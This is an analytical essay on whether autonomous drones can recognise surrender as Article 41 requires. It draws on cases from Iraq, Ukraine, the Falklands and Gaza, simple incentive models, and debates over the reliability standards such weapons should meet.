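In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American commanders said that Iraqi fighters near Nasiriyah had pretended to surrender and then fired on US Marines. Jasutis and colleagues don't name the town, but they describe at least two such ambushes, in which some of the Iraqis wore civilian clothes. They rely on a commentary that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, published on 26 March, while the invasion was still under way, and they cite no investigation. It is therefore unclear whether the men who signalled surrender were the ones who opened fire.

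The ambushes reportedly, and plausibly, made the Americans much more cautious and far more likely to shoot Iraqi soldiers who failed to behave correctly while surrendering. Other Iraqis then suffered for the ambushes, though they may have done nothing worse than move suddenly or misunderstand an order in English.

In 2001, during Sri Lanka's civil war, the army was reporting many dead Tamil Tiger fighters and very few prisoners. Its chief said the Tigers often hid armed fighters and suicide bombers among people who were surrendering, so his soldiers shot Tigers on sight. An army accused of killing prisoners would have reason to say this, and many Tigers carried cyanide capsules to avoid capture, which also reduced the number of prisoners. But if the chief's account was accurate, his soldiers had stopped accepting surrender.

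Investigators have looked more closely at the killings in Makiivka, a village in the Luhansk region that Ukrainian forces retook in November 2022. The United Nations' *Treatment of Prisoners of War and Persons Hors de Combat* (2023) describes a video in which at least eleven Russian soldiers come out of a basement, lay down their arms and lie on the ground in front of at least three Ukrainians. The last Russian to emerge opens fire, and more shooting can be heard. Later drone footage shows what appears to be the same group, all dead, seemingly in the positions they had taken on the ground.

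UN monitors judged the videos highly likely to be authentic but couldn't establish the full sequence of events. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for a forensic investigation, according to UN News' *Ukraine* (2022). The Moscow Times' *Visual Investigation Details Captive Russian Troops' Deaths By Shooting* (2022) reported that The New York Times had also verified the footage and that experts remained divided over whether it showed a war crime or self-defence. The answer depends largely on whether the Ukrainians hit the men on the ground while firing back at the gunman or shot them afterwards.

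Officials on each side stressed the part that suited them. Russia's parliament issued a statement that left out the man who opened fire, as the American broadcaster VOA pointed out. Ukraine's Luhansk regional prosecutor classified the incident as Russian perfidy, according to KHPG, a human rights group in Kharkiv. The UN said in its 2023 report that killing the men, if deliberate, would be a war crime. By then Ukraine had opened investigations into five cases of alleged mistreatment of prisoners but had brought none to court, and no verdict on Makiivka seems to have followed.

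The prosecutor's label fits only if the Russians staged the surrender as cover for the shooting. If the last man acted alone, the others were surrendering genuinely, and he may never have pretended to surrender. As with the white flag at Goose Green, one man's gunfire is poor evidence of what the people near him intended. A weapon that withdrew protection from a whole group as soon as one member fired would kill unarmed men lying face down.

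Makiivka doesn't seem to have made Ukraine less willing to take prisoners. The following month, *How to Surrender to a Drone* (Schneier, 2022) drew attention to the Ukrainian army's instructional video. In February 2026, a spokesman for one Ukrainian brigade said it had taken more prisoners in any week so far that year than in all of 2025, according to the Ukrainian military outlet ArmyInform (*More prisoners in a week than in all of last year*, 2026). These are signs of official policy and of one brigade's results, and they don't show whether soldiers who had watched the Makiivka video became quicker to shoot.

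### What each policy rewards

Sparrow points out that a weapon that can't recognize feigned surrender is easy to neutralize. Its targets can signal surrender whenever it is about to attack and start fighting again once it has moved on. If its designers make it discount the signal, it will kill people who are really surrendering.

A simple game makes the incentives clearer. An autonomous drone finds a fighter, who can either fight on or raise his hands. The drone's owner has already chosen how it will respond, and the fighter knows the policy. Suppose being alive and free is worth 1 to him, death 0, and captivity some amount *c* in between. If he fights on, he has a 30 percent chance of getting away and otherwise dies, so fighting is worth 0.3.

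If the drone always spares people with raised hands and then flies off, every fighter will raise his hands to save himself, whatever he plans to do next. The gesture is then no longer evidence of his intentions.

If the drone ignores the signal, raising his hands is worth less to a soldier than fighting, say 0.1, because he has to leave cover or let go of his rifle. Nobody who knows the policy will try to surrender, so even people who would gladly have become prisoners will keep shooting. This is also bad for the attacker because, as Sparrow points out, surrender saves lives on the winning side too. If somebody does make a clear gesture of surrender, the drone kills a person whom Article 41 protects.

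The remaining policy is for the drone to hold fire, keep watching and call a human, while staying ready to strike if he reaches for a weapon. Let *q* be the chance that someone takes him prisoner before the drone has to leave. Ignoring recognition errors, raising his hands is worth *qc* + (1 − *q*), because he becomes a prisoner if captors arrive and walks free if they don't. The table compares a reluctant fighter, for whom captivity is worth 0.6, with a determined one, for whom it is worth 0.2. Each raises his hands only if that is worth more than the 0.3 he gets from fighting.

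| Policy | Value of raising hands: reluctant fighter | Value of raising hands: determined fighter | Who raises his hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always spare | 1 | 1 | Both |
| Ignore the signal | 0.1 | 0.1 | Neither |
| Watch; captors arrive 9 times in 10 | 0.64 | 0.28 | Only the reluctant fighter |
| Watch; captors arrive half the time | 0.80 | 0.60 | Both |

Watching distinguishes the two fighters only if captors are likely to come. With these numbers, the determined fighter stops bluffing once *q*, the probability that captors arrive, exceeds 0.875. If they never come, a bluffer gains as much from watching as from always sparing, except that he has to keep his hands up until the drone's battery runs low. The values are invented, but with any plausible ones the policy would depend on who can reach the fighter in time.

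A fighter seldom knows how a drone will respond, but he may learn from what it does. When the Russians in the Kharkiv forest waved at a piloted drone, it hovered over them without dropping its munitions. ArmyInform's *Sick convicts and a deceived kenyan* (2025) calls this the decisive signal. An autonomous drone could give the same signal.

Waiting to be captured can also be deadly for someone who sincerely surrenders. In January 2026 a Ukrainian battalion published a video of four Russians leaving a dugout and following instructions from a drone's loudspeaker. A Russian drone struck them on the way, and only two survived, according to ArmyInform's *Our drone took prisoners — a Russian one killed them* (2026). If half of those who surrendered died while waiting for their captors or walking to them, surrender with certain capture would be worth 0.3 to the reluctant fighter, no better than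 fighting on.

Referring a suspected surrender to a human operator helps only in some cases. Sparrow points out that unless a human must approve every attack, the weapon won't refer a surrender it has failed to detect. Referral also fails when the enemy has jammed the data link or the fighting moves too fast for anyone to give a considered answer. Working without a link and reacting quickly are two of the main reasons to want an autonomous weapon. Even if a drone can only record what happens, investigators may be able to identify perfidy later, provided the recording survives.

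### The second raised hand

Suppose the determined fighter raises his hands, waits for the drone to leave and then shoots at an infantry patrol. An hour later, another drone finds him with his hands up again. It would be easy to program the drone to strike anyone who has already used the trick, but Sparrow argues that the attacker would need to be extremely confident that the first surrender was fake and that the second has the same motive.

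It is hard to establish that a man surrendering to a drone faked an earlier surrender, or that he is faking this one. The drone may have confused him with another man in the same trench, or he may have meant the first surrender and changed his mind when nobody came. Even if he was bluffing then, he has more reason to give up now that the trick has failed to save his position, and he may also have run out of ammunition or lost the comrades he was fighting beside.

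A fighter who has faked surrender may still surrender later. His hostile act ends his protection, but Article 41 doesn't limit him to one surrender. The earlier trick is evidence against applying Buchan's presumption of protection to him, and Sparrow accepts that soldiers may sometimes attack people who appear to be surrendering if it is reasonable to conclude that they are pretending. But the decision to attack should depend on what the fighter intends now. Even if four out of five people who had bluffed once were bluffing again, one in five of those killed by a drone that struck them all would have been sincere. Striking them all would also give anyone who had ever bluffed a reason to fight to the death.

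A fighter who surrenders may return to battle without having deceived anyone. Sparrow thinks soldiers who surrender to a machine may take up arms again after a reasonable time if the machine can't take them into custody and no crewed unit nearby can. He doesn't say how long a reasonable time is. A soldier who sincerely gives up, waits all afternoon and rejoins his unit at dusk hasn't committed perfidy, because he never intended to betray anyone's trust.

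It is harder to judge a soldier who plans from the start to rejoin his unit as soon as the drone has gone. He has faked a surrender, but if he kills someone the next day in an unrelated fight, the death didn't result from the trust he invited, so Article 37 probably doesn't cover it either. From the air, his behaviour looks the same as a genuine surrender.

Sparrow worried that armies would notice this and come to treat every surrender to a machine as a trick, which he thought would be disastrous. Their suspicion would be partly justified, since many of the people their drones had spared would be fighting again. But those people would have returned to fighting because no one was there to take them prisoner, and shooting people who surrender wouldn't fix that.

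### Whether a machine can afford to wait

A soldier who hesitates when an enemy fakes surrender may die. The Marines in Iraq had good reason to fire quickly, and the law makes some allowance for what a reasonable person can do in such danger. An uncrewed drone has no one aboard who could die if it waited. If nine out of ten surrenders were fake, a drone that always waited might be destroyed or miss its chance to strike nine times for each person it rightly spared. Small attack drones cost a few hundred dollars each, so an army could afford to lose many this way. On this argument, designers should make the weapon hold fire much more readily than a soldier would when a surrender is in doubt.

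The argument works well for a drone hunting far behind enemy lines, but less well when the attacker's own troops rely on the drone for protection. Michigan Public's *Inside a secret Ukrainian drone command post* (2024) describes a common Ukrainian tactic in which infantry in a trench fire machine guns at approaching Russians until the Russians lie down, and drones then kill them. If a Russian raises his hands and the drone hovers instead of attacking, the soldiers in the trench bear the risk that he is faking.

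The risk from a feigned surrender depends on what the attacker can do while the drone watches him. As long as his hands are up, he isn't advancing or shooting. A drone that explodes on impact can attack only once, so it is reasonable to use it to keep one attacker still for several minutes. Sparrow similarly argues that a weapon that attacks only people who are firing can be valuable merely because its presence makes them stop. The danger is that the attacker will grab his rifle or a grenade. Even a drone hovering close by might need two seconds to reach him, which is long enough for him to throw the grenade. The drone may also run out of battery, or several attackers may raise their hands while the rest keep coming, leaving too few drones for both groups.

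Nearby infantry also make bluffing less attractive, because they can keep the man covered and take him prisoner, which raises *q* in the game. Far behind the lines, a bluffer will probably get away with it, but he poses little immediate threat to the attacker's troops. The waiting policy works worst on the ground between the two, where an enemy soldier is close enough to threaten a trench but nobody can safely go out to collect him. In Ukraine, where drones from both sides watch the front, that ground can be several kilometres deep.

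The troops' losses could also change the policy. After the ambushes in Iraq, individual soldiers decided how much more readily to shoot, and some presumably stayed patient. A commander whose troops had died because drones waited could order a software change that made every drone in the fleet less likely to spare people, perhaps overnight. Drones can risk being deceived when little is lost by it, but that would protect people who surrender only until the deception began to harm soldiers.

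Danger to those troops is a good reason to have a second drone or a machine gunner cover a man with his hands up, and to strike him if he reaches for a weapon. It doesn't justify ignoring the gesture, because Article 41 protects a person who clearly surrenders even if others before him feigned surrender.

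## How often humans get it wrong, and what standard machines should meet

People usually judge a machine's ability to recognize surrender against a human soldier's, often without knowing how well soldiers do. Inquiries, logs or eyewitness accounts document four cases well enough to trace what went wrong. Someone may miss a surrender signal, misread it, read it correctly but not tell the people who are shooting, follow a bad rule about it, or not want to spare the person.

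### Four cases

Lieutenant James Barry, who commanded a platoon of British paratroopers, died in the white-flag incident at Goose Green on 28 May 1982. Hours after the battle, Major Chris Keeble, the battalion's acting commander, accused the Argentines of showing a white flag and then fighting on, according to a report at the time by the New Zealand news agency NZPA. ParaData, an archive on Britain's airborne forces, instead describes a misunderstanding in which Barry and the Argentines each thought the other side wanted to surrender, and friendly fire from nearby Darwin Hill added to the confusion.

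On that account, each side wrongly believed the other was surrendering, because a white flag doesn't show which side is giving up. Communication apparently failed as well, since British troops on the hill were shooting while Barry was trying to end the fight. The mistake was deadly because Barry had to walk into the open to accept a surrender.

In November 2004, a marine in a Fallujah mosque shot a wounded man who was in the same room. Marines had fought insurgents there the day before, killing ten and wounding five. They disarmed the wounded, bandaged them and left them for evacuation. Sites (2004), in *Open Letter to Devil Dogs of the 3.1*, describes what he filmed the next day as a cameraman working for NBC. A different squad had entered the mosque after reports that insurgents were back, and most of the wounded men had new gunshot wounds. A marine shouted that one of them was faking death,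 and shot him. Sites had seen the man breathe but not otherwise move. When Sites told the marines that these were the previous day's wounded, the marine who had fired said, "I didn't know, sir."

Communication failed first, because apparently nobody had told the second squad about the disarmed men. The marine then interpreted stillness as a trick. He had some reason to suspect one, since he had reportedly been shot in the face the day before, and insurgents were said to have killed a marine a block away by booby-trapping a body. But Sites was troubled that the marine then walked past another wounded man, who was moving under a blanket that could have hidden a weapon. Fear of a trick does not easily explain why he shot one man and ignored the other. Unwillingness to spare the wounded may also have played a part, though Sites didn't claim to know what the marine was thinking.

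The Marine Corps brought no charges. Investigators interviewed 22 marines and reviewed the video, autopsies and ballistics tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Review Clears Marine Who Was Filmed Killing Iraqi Insurgent*. The marine, a corporal, admitted killing three men in the mosque and said he had believed they were a threat. Major General Richard Natonski concluded that the corporal could reasonably have believed this of the man in the video, whose left arm was hidden behind his head. CBS News' *No Charges In Fallujah Shooting* reported that the rules for the assault also allowed marines to kill men of military age they judged to have hostile intent, even if those men hadn't fired first.

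Commenting on the decision in *No Charges over Shooting in Fallujah Mosque*, Dworkin (2005) wrote that the law protects fighters who are clearly incapacitated but allows force against any who might still be able to attack. Taken literally, that would protect very few wounded people, because almost anyone whose hand is hidden might be holding a grenade. The phrase "should be recognized" in Article 41 seems to require more effort to find out whether someone is incapacitated. One marine could have covered the man with a rifle while another searched him, which is what Sites thought might be about to happen.

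On 22 February 2007, an Apache crew near Baghdad correctly recognized a surrender but attacked anyway, according to a log that WikiLeaks obtained. The crew was pursuing two insurgents after a mortar attack. The men got into a dump truck, came under fire and "came out wanting to surrender". The crew reported this and was told that a lawyer had said the men couldn't surrender to an aircraft and were still valid targets. *US Apache guns down surrendering insurgents* (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2011) reports that the crew fired a missile and missed, the men ran into a shack, and the crew got permission to attack again and killed both. Channel 4 News, which also reported on the log, could not independently verify its authenticity.

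The mistake here was in the legal advice the crew received. It was hard to reconcile even with a 2005 American military handbook, under which people could surrender "by any means that communicates the intent to give up". Claude Bruderlein, a specialist in humanitarian policy at Harvard, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that if the log was accurate, the crew and the officer who cleared the attack had committed war crimes, but the lawyer had not.

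Other helicopter crews in Iraq accepted surrenders. Six weeks earlier, a helicopter fired eight rockets at a truck, and two men climbed out and surrendered to the crew, then ground troops came to detain them. In another log that Channel 4 News quotes, a helicopter team kept a surviving insurgent in sight until troops arrived. The Apache crew might have been able to do the same, since they stayed to watch the wrecked shack for about twenty minutes.

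In the last case, three Israeli hostages, Yotam Haim, Samar Talalka and Alon Shamriz, escaped their captors in Gaza City. On 15 December 2023 they walked shirtless towards Israeli troops, one carrying a stick with a white cloth. A soldier in a building several dozen metres away thought Hamas was luring the troops into a trap, according to *Initial IDF probe* (Fabian, 2023). He opened fire, killed two of the hostages and shouted "terrorists!" The third fled, wounded.

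About fifteen minutes later, the battalion commander heard shouts for help in Hebrew, ordered his troops to hold their fire and called to the man to come out. Two soldiers shot him as he emerged. They hadn't heard the order over the noise of a tank, according to the Israeli army's account of its own inquiry, *The Findings of the Investigation into the Circumstances of the Deaths* (IDF, 2023). The last death was therefore mainly a failure of communication. The commander already understood enough to order a halt, and a better view of the man would not have helped the two soldiers hear the order.

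The first two deaths are harder to classify. The IDF found that the soldier had a limited view of where the man with the cloth was standing, so the error may have been partly one of perception. But the army had been misinterpreting signs of the hostages for days. On 10 December soldiers heard cries of "help" and "hostages" in Hebrew from a building and thought they were a trick. On 14 December a drone filmed signs reading "SOS" and "Help, 3 hostages" about 200 metres from where the men later died, and the troops suspected a booby trap. They had encountered real traps before, and Fabian reports that some people in the area who seemed unarmed had turned out to be suicide bombers.

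The rules seem to have been adequate. Israel's chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said the soldiers had broken regulations against firing on someone who tries to surrender with a white flag, according to The Times of Israel's *Defense chiefs take blame for hostage killings, note complexities of Gaza battlefield*. He said the hostages "did everything so that we would understand", including taking off their shirts to show they weren't carrying bombs.

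The hostages were civilians, so the law protected them whether or not they surrendered, and the case isn't strictly a missed surrender. It is still relevant to how soldiers read signals. The soldier who fired first took the men for enemies and expected a trap, even though they were bare-chested and showing a white cloth, the same signs a fighter might use to surrender.

### Misreading a surrender and refusing one

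Some soldiers make a mistake about the facts and kill someone without realizing that they have surrendered, while others recognize the surrender and shoot anyway. The Apache crew did the latter, though they believed the law allowed it. Soldiers who kill prisoners out of revenge, or because guarding them is inconvenient, are clearer examples of knowing killing. The killings at Makiivka could be of either kind, depending on when the shots were fired.

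Machines could change the rates of mistaken and deliberate killings in different ways. A drone that holds its fire whenever it detects a surrender won't shoot a prisoner in revenge, so it might kill fewer people who have surrendered than soldiers do, even if it recognizes surrender less well. Training and better cameras reduce only mistaken killings. Discipline and prosecution mainly reduce deliberate ones, though the prospect of prosecution may also make careless soldiers check more carefully.

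A drone spares people only if its owner has set it to. In Iraq, the lawyer's advice led one crew to kill two men, while other crews accepted surrenders. If an army had written the same advice into the software of every aircraft, none would have accepted a surrender. Human soldiers vary by person and unit in how often they refuse surrenders, but a fleet of identical drones would probably refuse almost all of them or almost none. A machine might also not have reported the surrender and waited for an answer, as the Apache crew did. Mark Ellis, director of the International Bar Association, told Channel 4 News that he doubted the lawyer's reasoning but welcomed the crew's access to legal advice.

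### What is known about human error rates

Nobody seems to have measured how often soldiers fail to recognize surrender. That would require counting the people who tried to surrender as well as the people soldiers shot, and armies don't appear to keep such a count.

The nearest figures concern other kinds of misidentification. Trabucco and Heller cite research on the 1991 Gulf War that attributed 24 percent of American casualties to friendly fire. Friendly fire also accounted for 27 of the 35 American tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles destroyed. They add that human cognitive errors cause 80 to 85 percent of such accidents. They also cite the analyst Larry Lewis's claim that misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in Afghanistan, though this figure presumably covers only attacks by American and allied forces.

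These numbers show that misidentification can do a lot of harm, but they aren't error rates. American gunners destroyed 27 of their own side's vehicles, and the Iraqis destroyed eight. If the Iraqis had destroyed 81, friendly fire's share of the losses would have fallen from 77 percent to 25 percent without the gunners becoming any more accurate. To calculate an error rate, we would need to know how many times gunners looked at an American vehicle and correctly held their fire.

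Psychologists have found some of the reasons for such mistakes. Stress narrows attention and makes people act without checking the consequences. Gunners expect to see enemies, so they notice the features of an unfamiliar vehicle that match an enemy vehicle. Trabucco and Heller describe an experiment in which people holding a gun were more likely to classify objects in other people's hands as guns. They connect this to an incident in Afghanistan in which American soldiers fired on women and girls who were cutting grass. The soldiers mistook sickles for guns and the group for men because they saw no headscarves, which the women were using to carry the grass. These findings suggest which errors to expect when someone surrenders, but they don't show how often those errors would happen.

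Famous cases can't supply the missing rate, because people remember failures and forget routine successes. The morning after Barry's death, the Argentine garrison at Goose Green surrendered after overnight negotiations, according to an official despatch in The Gazette, the British government's journal of record. The Gazette also reports that on 14 June, with large numbers of Argentines near Port Stanley abandoning their weapons, commanders ordered British troops to fire only in self-defence. Judging the Falklands War by the white flag incident at Goose Green would leave out the far larger number of people who surrendered safely.

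Some failures are also missing from the records. A leaked video from July 2004 appears to show an American helicopter killing a man who had got out of his car with his hands raised or behind his head. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that the corresponding log listed the destroyed vehicle and a dead man by the road but no attempt to surrender, so a researcher searching the logs for "surrender" would have missed him. The Fallujah shooting became public because a cameraman was in the room. In Gaza, soldiers suspected afterwards that the men they had killed were hostages and sent the bodies to Israel for examination. If the men had been Hamas fighters, there might have been no inquiry. The true rate of missed surrenders could therefore be much lower or much higher than the notorious cases suggest.

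### Three standards

Sparrow distinguishes three levels of reliability that we might demand of a machine. The lowest, which he calls the empirical standard of human warfighters, requires a machine to recognize surrender about as well as soldiers actually do in the field, including soldiers who are tired, frightened or careless. If machines do better than that, replacing soldiers with them in the same role should save the lives of some people who surrender.

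His "reasonable expectation standard" is higher because it is based on what we expect of soldiers, and some fall short by looking carelessly or not at all. Before firing, a conscientious soldier makes every reasonable effort to find out whether an enemy has surrendered, and a machine would have to do as well as that soldier. This standard is close to Article 41's test of what an attacker should have recognized.

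The highest standard is near perfection. Sparrow points out that whether soldiers deserve blame is a separate question from what they were obliged to do. On this view, soldiers are obliged never to attack someone who has surrendered, but we excuse the honest mistakes of conscientious soldiers because human senses and attention are limited. That excuse may not apply to a machine, whose performance has no obvious upper limit. Sparrow asks only for near perfection because no amount of testing can prove that a system will never fail.

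The choice between these standards depends partly on why it is wrong to attack people who have surrendered. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, thinks the rule exists to reduce the harm of war. Sparrow says that consequentialists should clearly favour the empirical standard, because a machine that meets it will reduce that harm. In Kantian or other duty-based ethics, a person who surrenders has a claim on the attacker that doesn't depend on how other soldiers behave. Someone who accepts this should demand at least the reasonable expectation standard, since we owe that person as much when we send a robot as when we send a soldier. The duty-based view can also support near perfection, if the claim is to complete protection rather than just reasonable care. Sparrow finds that case more debatable and doesn't settle which standard is right.

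He is a little hasty on the consequentialist side. A machine that matches human soldiers leaves the number of deaths unchanged, and even one that does better per encounter could raise the total. Suppose drones kill half as large a share of the surrendering people they meet as infantry do, but are so cheap that an army uses them to reach three times as many. Deaths would rise by half. A consequentialist would also have to consider how the war would otherwise have gone, including the soldiers whom artillery would have killed before they could surrender.

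### Arkin's case for the human benchmark

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, is the best-known defender of the empirical standard. He calls the human record of obeying the laws of war "dismal" and argues that if machines could do better, using them would save innocent lives and could become a moral requirement. Arkin was writing about attacks on civilians and others whom the law protects, and Sparrow extends the argument to surrender.

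Trabucco and Heller list his six reasons for thinking that machines could do better, and several fit the four cases well. A machine has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can risk being destroyed to gather more information before it fires. It doesn't feel the fear, anger or exhaustion that may have affected the marine in Fallujah. It isn't prone to "scenario fulfillment", the tendency to disregard information that doesn't fit what one expects, which seems to describe how Israeli troops treated a week of signs from the hostages. It can combine information from many sources faster than a person can. Its sensors will eventually be far better than human eyes. And when it works alongside soldiers, it can report their violations, which might have put the July 2004 killing on record.

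Better sensors would have helped least. A poor view of the person seems to have contributed only in Gaza, and even there a drone had already filmed the hostages' signs. Faster processing would have helped only if the information had reached the weapon. Some Marines knew that the wounded men in Fallujah had been disarmed, but an autonomous weapon without a data link would have had no more information about this than the second squad had.

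Machines are probably also prone to scenario fulfillment. Trabucco and Heller write that an autonomous weapon won't assume that civilians are taking part in the fighting just because it expects to find the enemy there. But a recognition system learns what to expect from its training data. If an army trained one on footage from a district where nearly everyone was a fighter and many surrenders were fake, the system could learn to discount a white cloth much as the soldier in Gaza did, even though it feels no fear.

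Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, doubts that machines will match even human performance. In a 2012 article that Trabucco and Heller quote, he argued that sensors might establish that something is human but "could not tell us much else", and he thought the common-sense reasoning needed on a battlefield was probably beyond computation. Although the claim about sensors is now outdated, the one about common sense fits the four cases, because most of the errors came after somebody had seen the signal.

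Someone could accept all of Arkin's predictions about machines and still reject his benchmark, because the human average includes soldiers who were negligent and soldiers who killed people they knew had surrendered. It would be strange to approve a weapon because it kills surrendering people slightly less often than a group that includes war criminals, and we don't hold recruits to that standard. Arkin could reply that the people who surrender would still be better off. Trabucco and Heller argue similarly that banning machines that obey the law better than soldiers do would mean preferring more deaths to fewer.

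That reply compares the machine only with soldiers as they perform now, but armies can also improve soldiers' performance. Fabian reports that after the Gaza shooting, the IDF sent troops new instructions to watch for raised hands, clothing and people speaking Hebrew. Halevi also told them to take a moment to examine a person before firing if there was no immediate threat. Trabucco and Heller doubt that training can do much about bias in combat, because the known methods require slow, deliberate reasoning. A drone could give a soldier some of the time this reasoning needs by watching the person while the soldier decides. If a soldier and drone together killed fewer surrendering people than either a soldier or an autonomous weapon alone, a consequentialist should prefer the combination, and beating the average soldier would not be enough to justify the autonomous weapon.

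### One machine, different verdicts

A made-up example shows how far apart the standards are. Suppose 1,000 people surrender, 800 in plain view and 200 in smoke or darkness. The table shows how many of them each kind of attacker would kill.

| Attacker | In plain view (800) | In smoke or darkness (200) | Total killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers as they actually behave | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Conscientious soldiers | 8 | 42 | 50 |
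| Machine | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Same machine with a thermal camera | 24 | 16 | 40 |

Without the thermal camera, the machine kills 80 people. It meets the empirical standard, because actual soldiers kill 120, but fails the reasonable expectation standard, because conscientious soldiers kill 50. It also falls far short of near perfection, if that means no more than one death in 1,000.

Whether the machine passes depends on whether we count deaths or recognition errors. Suppose that actual soldiers killed 120 people who were surrendering, and that they recognized the surrender of 50 of them and shot them anyway. The soldiers then misread only 70 surrenders, while the machine misread 80. The machine is worse than the soldiers at recognizing surrender, and it kills fewer people only because it never shoots anyone whose surrender it has recognized.

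With the thermal camera, the machine kills 40 people, fewer than the conscientious soldiers do, so it appears to pass the reasonable expectation standard too. But in plain view it still kills 24 people where the soldiers would kill eight. It would kill at least 16 people whom a careful soldier would have spared, perhaps because they surrendered with rifles slung across their backs. A consequentialist can weigh these deaths against the 26 lives saved in the smoke. That is harder to do on a duty-based view, because someone standing in daylight with both hands up is owed reasonable care, and the machine's good results in the dark don't give that person such care. The machine would have to meet the standard in each kind of situation, or its commander would have to use it only in smoke and darkness.

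The standards also differ in how easy they are to test. To show with 95 percent confidence that a machine misses fewer than one surrender in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 varied, realistic trials without a miss. That would be expensive, but it would require no data on human performance. Testers could estimate the reasonable expectation standard by showing the same scenes to well-trained soldiers who have been told to take care. The empirical standard is the least demanding of the three, but nobody can yet show that a machine meets it, because nobody knows how often soldiers in battle kill people who are trying to surrender.

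## Whether the duty can be written as a specification

Engineers building a drone to meet any of these standards would need requirements about things a sensor can measure, with thresholds. "The drone shall comply with Article 41" is too vague, because a tester couldn't use it to mark a trial as a pass or a fail. Four phrases in the article matter most, and each has a plausible measurable substitute that fails in some cases.

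### Article 41 as requirements

An engineer might translate "clearly expresses an intention to surrender" into a rule that a drone must not strike a person whose wrists have both been above the shoulders for at least one second and who has no weapon in either hand. Testers could check this with actors and a stopwatch. But a soldier who walks out holding his rifle flat above his head has made his intention fairly plain, and the drone would still strike him because he is holding a weapon.

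Devitt and colleagues suggest that software could look for a sequence of actions in which a person holds a gun, discards it, then raises both hands away from it. They show stills from trials in which a classifier labelled a person with a white flag, another with hands behind the head, and two people with raised hands apart from a rifle. They give no error rates. The sequence is better evidence than a pose alone, but if a soldier threw his rifle away before the drone arrived, the software could detect only the raised hands.

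Sparrow argues that people who surrender intend to stop fighting, to have others notice this, and to signal it so plainly that missing it would be unreasonable. But how plain a signal is depends on who is watching. A soldier who thinks a person is watching through the camera may plead or point at a wound, and a list of poses is unlikely to include either.

To identify a wounded man who is "incapable of defending himself", a specification could require no coordinated limb movement for ten seconds and no weapon within a metre. This test would fail to protect a man who has passed out on top of his own rifle. Removing the weapon condition would protect him, but it would also protect every sniper who lies still for ten seconds.

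If a "hostile act" were defined as a muzzle flash, a weapon pointed at someone or a throwing motion, the definition would include a soldier throwing away his grenades before he surrenders and miss a man radioing coordinates to his artillery.

"Should be recognized" needs a different kind of stand-in, because it describes what the attacker ought to notice. Testers could show recordings to ten trained soldiers and count a surrender as recognizable if at least nine of them spot it. The specification would then require the machine to recognize at least 99 percent of those surrenders. If the recordings come from the drone's own camera, however, a blurrier camera makes the test easier, because the soldiers will spot fewer surrenders and the machine will have fewer to find. The soldiers should therefore watch footage from the best sensor the attacker could feasibly have used.

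### Whether a weapon needs the whole concept

The ICRC would predict these failures. It holds that assessments of who is protected "cannot be reduced to mathematical formulae or numerical values" that designers could code into a target profile. An engineer can revise the requirement to cover a rifle held overhead, but somebody will then surrender in a way the revision doesn't cover.

The best reply is that a weapon needs only a rule that permits strikes on people who are clearly unprotected, even if the rule doesn't correctly draw the line between protected and unprotected people. The weapon could leave alone everyone it is unsure about, including many people it could lawfully attack.

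Devitt and colleagues defend a related idea, a "minimally-just" machine they call MinAI. It would only enforce prohibitions, blocking attacks when it recognizes protected symbols, protected places or basic signs of surrender. They contrast it with MaxAI, which would also work out when lethal action is ethically required, a problem they consider much harder.

MinAI is most convincing as a check on a human operator. In the proposal's list of possible errors, a protected person comes to harm only if the operator and the machine both fail to recognize that the person is protected. If the operator misses 10 percent of surrenders, the machine misses 20 percent and their errors are independent, together they miss only 2 percent. An autonomous weapon has no operator to catch the machine's mistakes, so it misses the full 20 percent. A machine that only recognizes what it must not attack is therefore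 conservative when a person chooses the targets, but not necessarily when it attacks everything else by default.

If the rule is cautious, the reply to the ICRC shows that a formula can be good enough without capturing the whole legal concept. But somebody still has to decide how many lawful targets to give up for each protected person spared, and no measurement can settle that. The ICRC is therefore still right that the underlying legal assessments are "values-based", although a human can make the value judgement when setting the threshold. A cautious rule can also fail through bad perception, for example if the software classifies sunlight on a helmet as a muzzle flash.

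### Sparing listed signs or striking only on hostile conduct

Designers could give a weapon a sign list, so that it attacks any enemy soldier except those who match a protected sign, such as raised hands or a motionless body. Or they could give it a conduct rule, which extends the rule suggested earlier for the wounded, so that it attacks only people who are firing, aiming or throwing something, or who did so a few seconds ago. The table applies both rules to some simple cases, using the stand-ins above and assuming that the sensors work perfectly.

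| What the drone sees | Sign list | Conduct rule | Protected by Article 41? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier firing from a trench | Strike | Strike | No |
| Hands up, rifle on the ground | Spare | Spare | Yes |
| Walking out with a rifle held overhead | Strike | Spare | Probably |
| Unconscious on top of a rifle | Strike | Spare | Yes |
| Asleep beside a rifle | Strike | Spare | No |
| Carrying shells to a mortar | Strike | Spare | No |
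| Fired five seconds ago, now has both hands up | Spare | Strike, if the rule looks back further than five seconds | Yes |

The designs differ mainly in how the software handles something unfamiliar. Software using the sign list treats it as a target, so any gap in the list can get someone killed, whereas a gap in the conduct rule usually means that a lawful target survives.

The conduct rule has to depend on what a person is doing, though, and not just on their status. Sparrow describes a simple way for a machine to identify enemy troops by looking for a heat signature the size of a human body within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. That is positive evidence that somebody is a soldier, but a man who has put his rifle down at his feet and raised his hands still fits the description. Hinck and colleagues likewise suggest that software could recognize combatants and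 exclude everyone else. That protects surrendering soldiers only if "combatant" means a person who is fighting at that moment.

The sign list does better in the last row because evidence of hostile conduct goes out of date. A soldier under attack may surrender within seconds of firing. The obvious fix is to combine the two tests, so that the weapon strikes only if it has detected recent hostile conduct and detects no listed sign that the person is protected. It would also have to keep checking until it can no longer turn away.

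In a hypothetical case, drones detect 1,000 soldiers, of whom 150 are visibly fighting, 800 are lawful targets doing something else, and 50 are surrendering or incapacitated. If drones using the sign list recognize 33 of the 50, they attack the other 17 along with all 950 lawful targets. Under the conduct rule, they might recognize 135 of the 150 who are fighting and mistake one protected person for an attacker. The army would then give up 815 lawful strikes to spare 16 more protected people, which many commanders would dislike. But the drones would attack one protected person for every 135 lawful targets, compared with one for about every 56 under the sign list.

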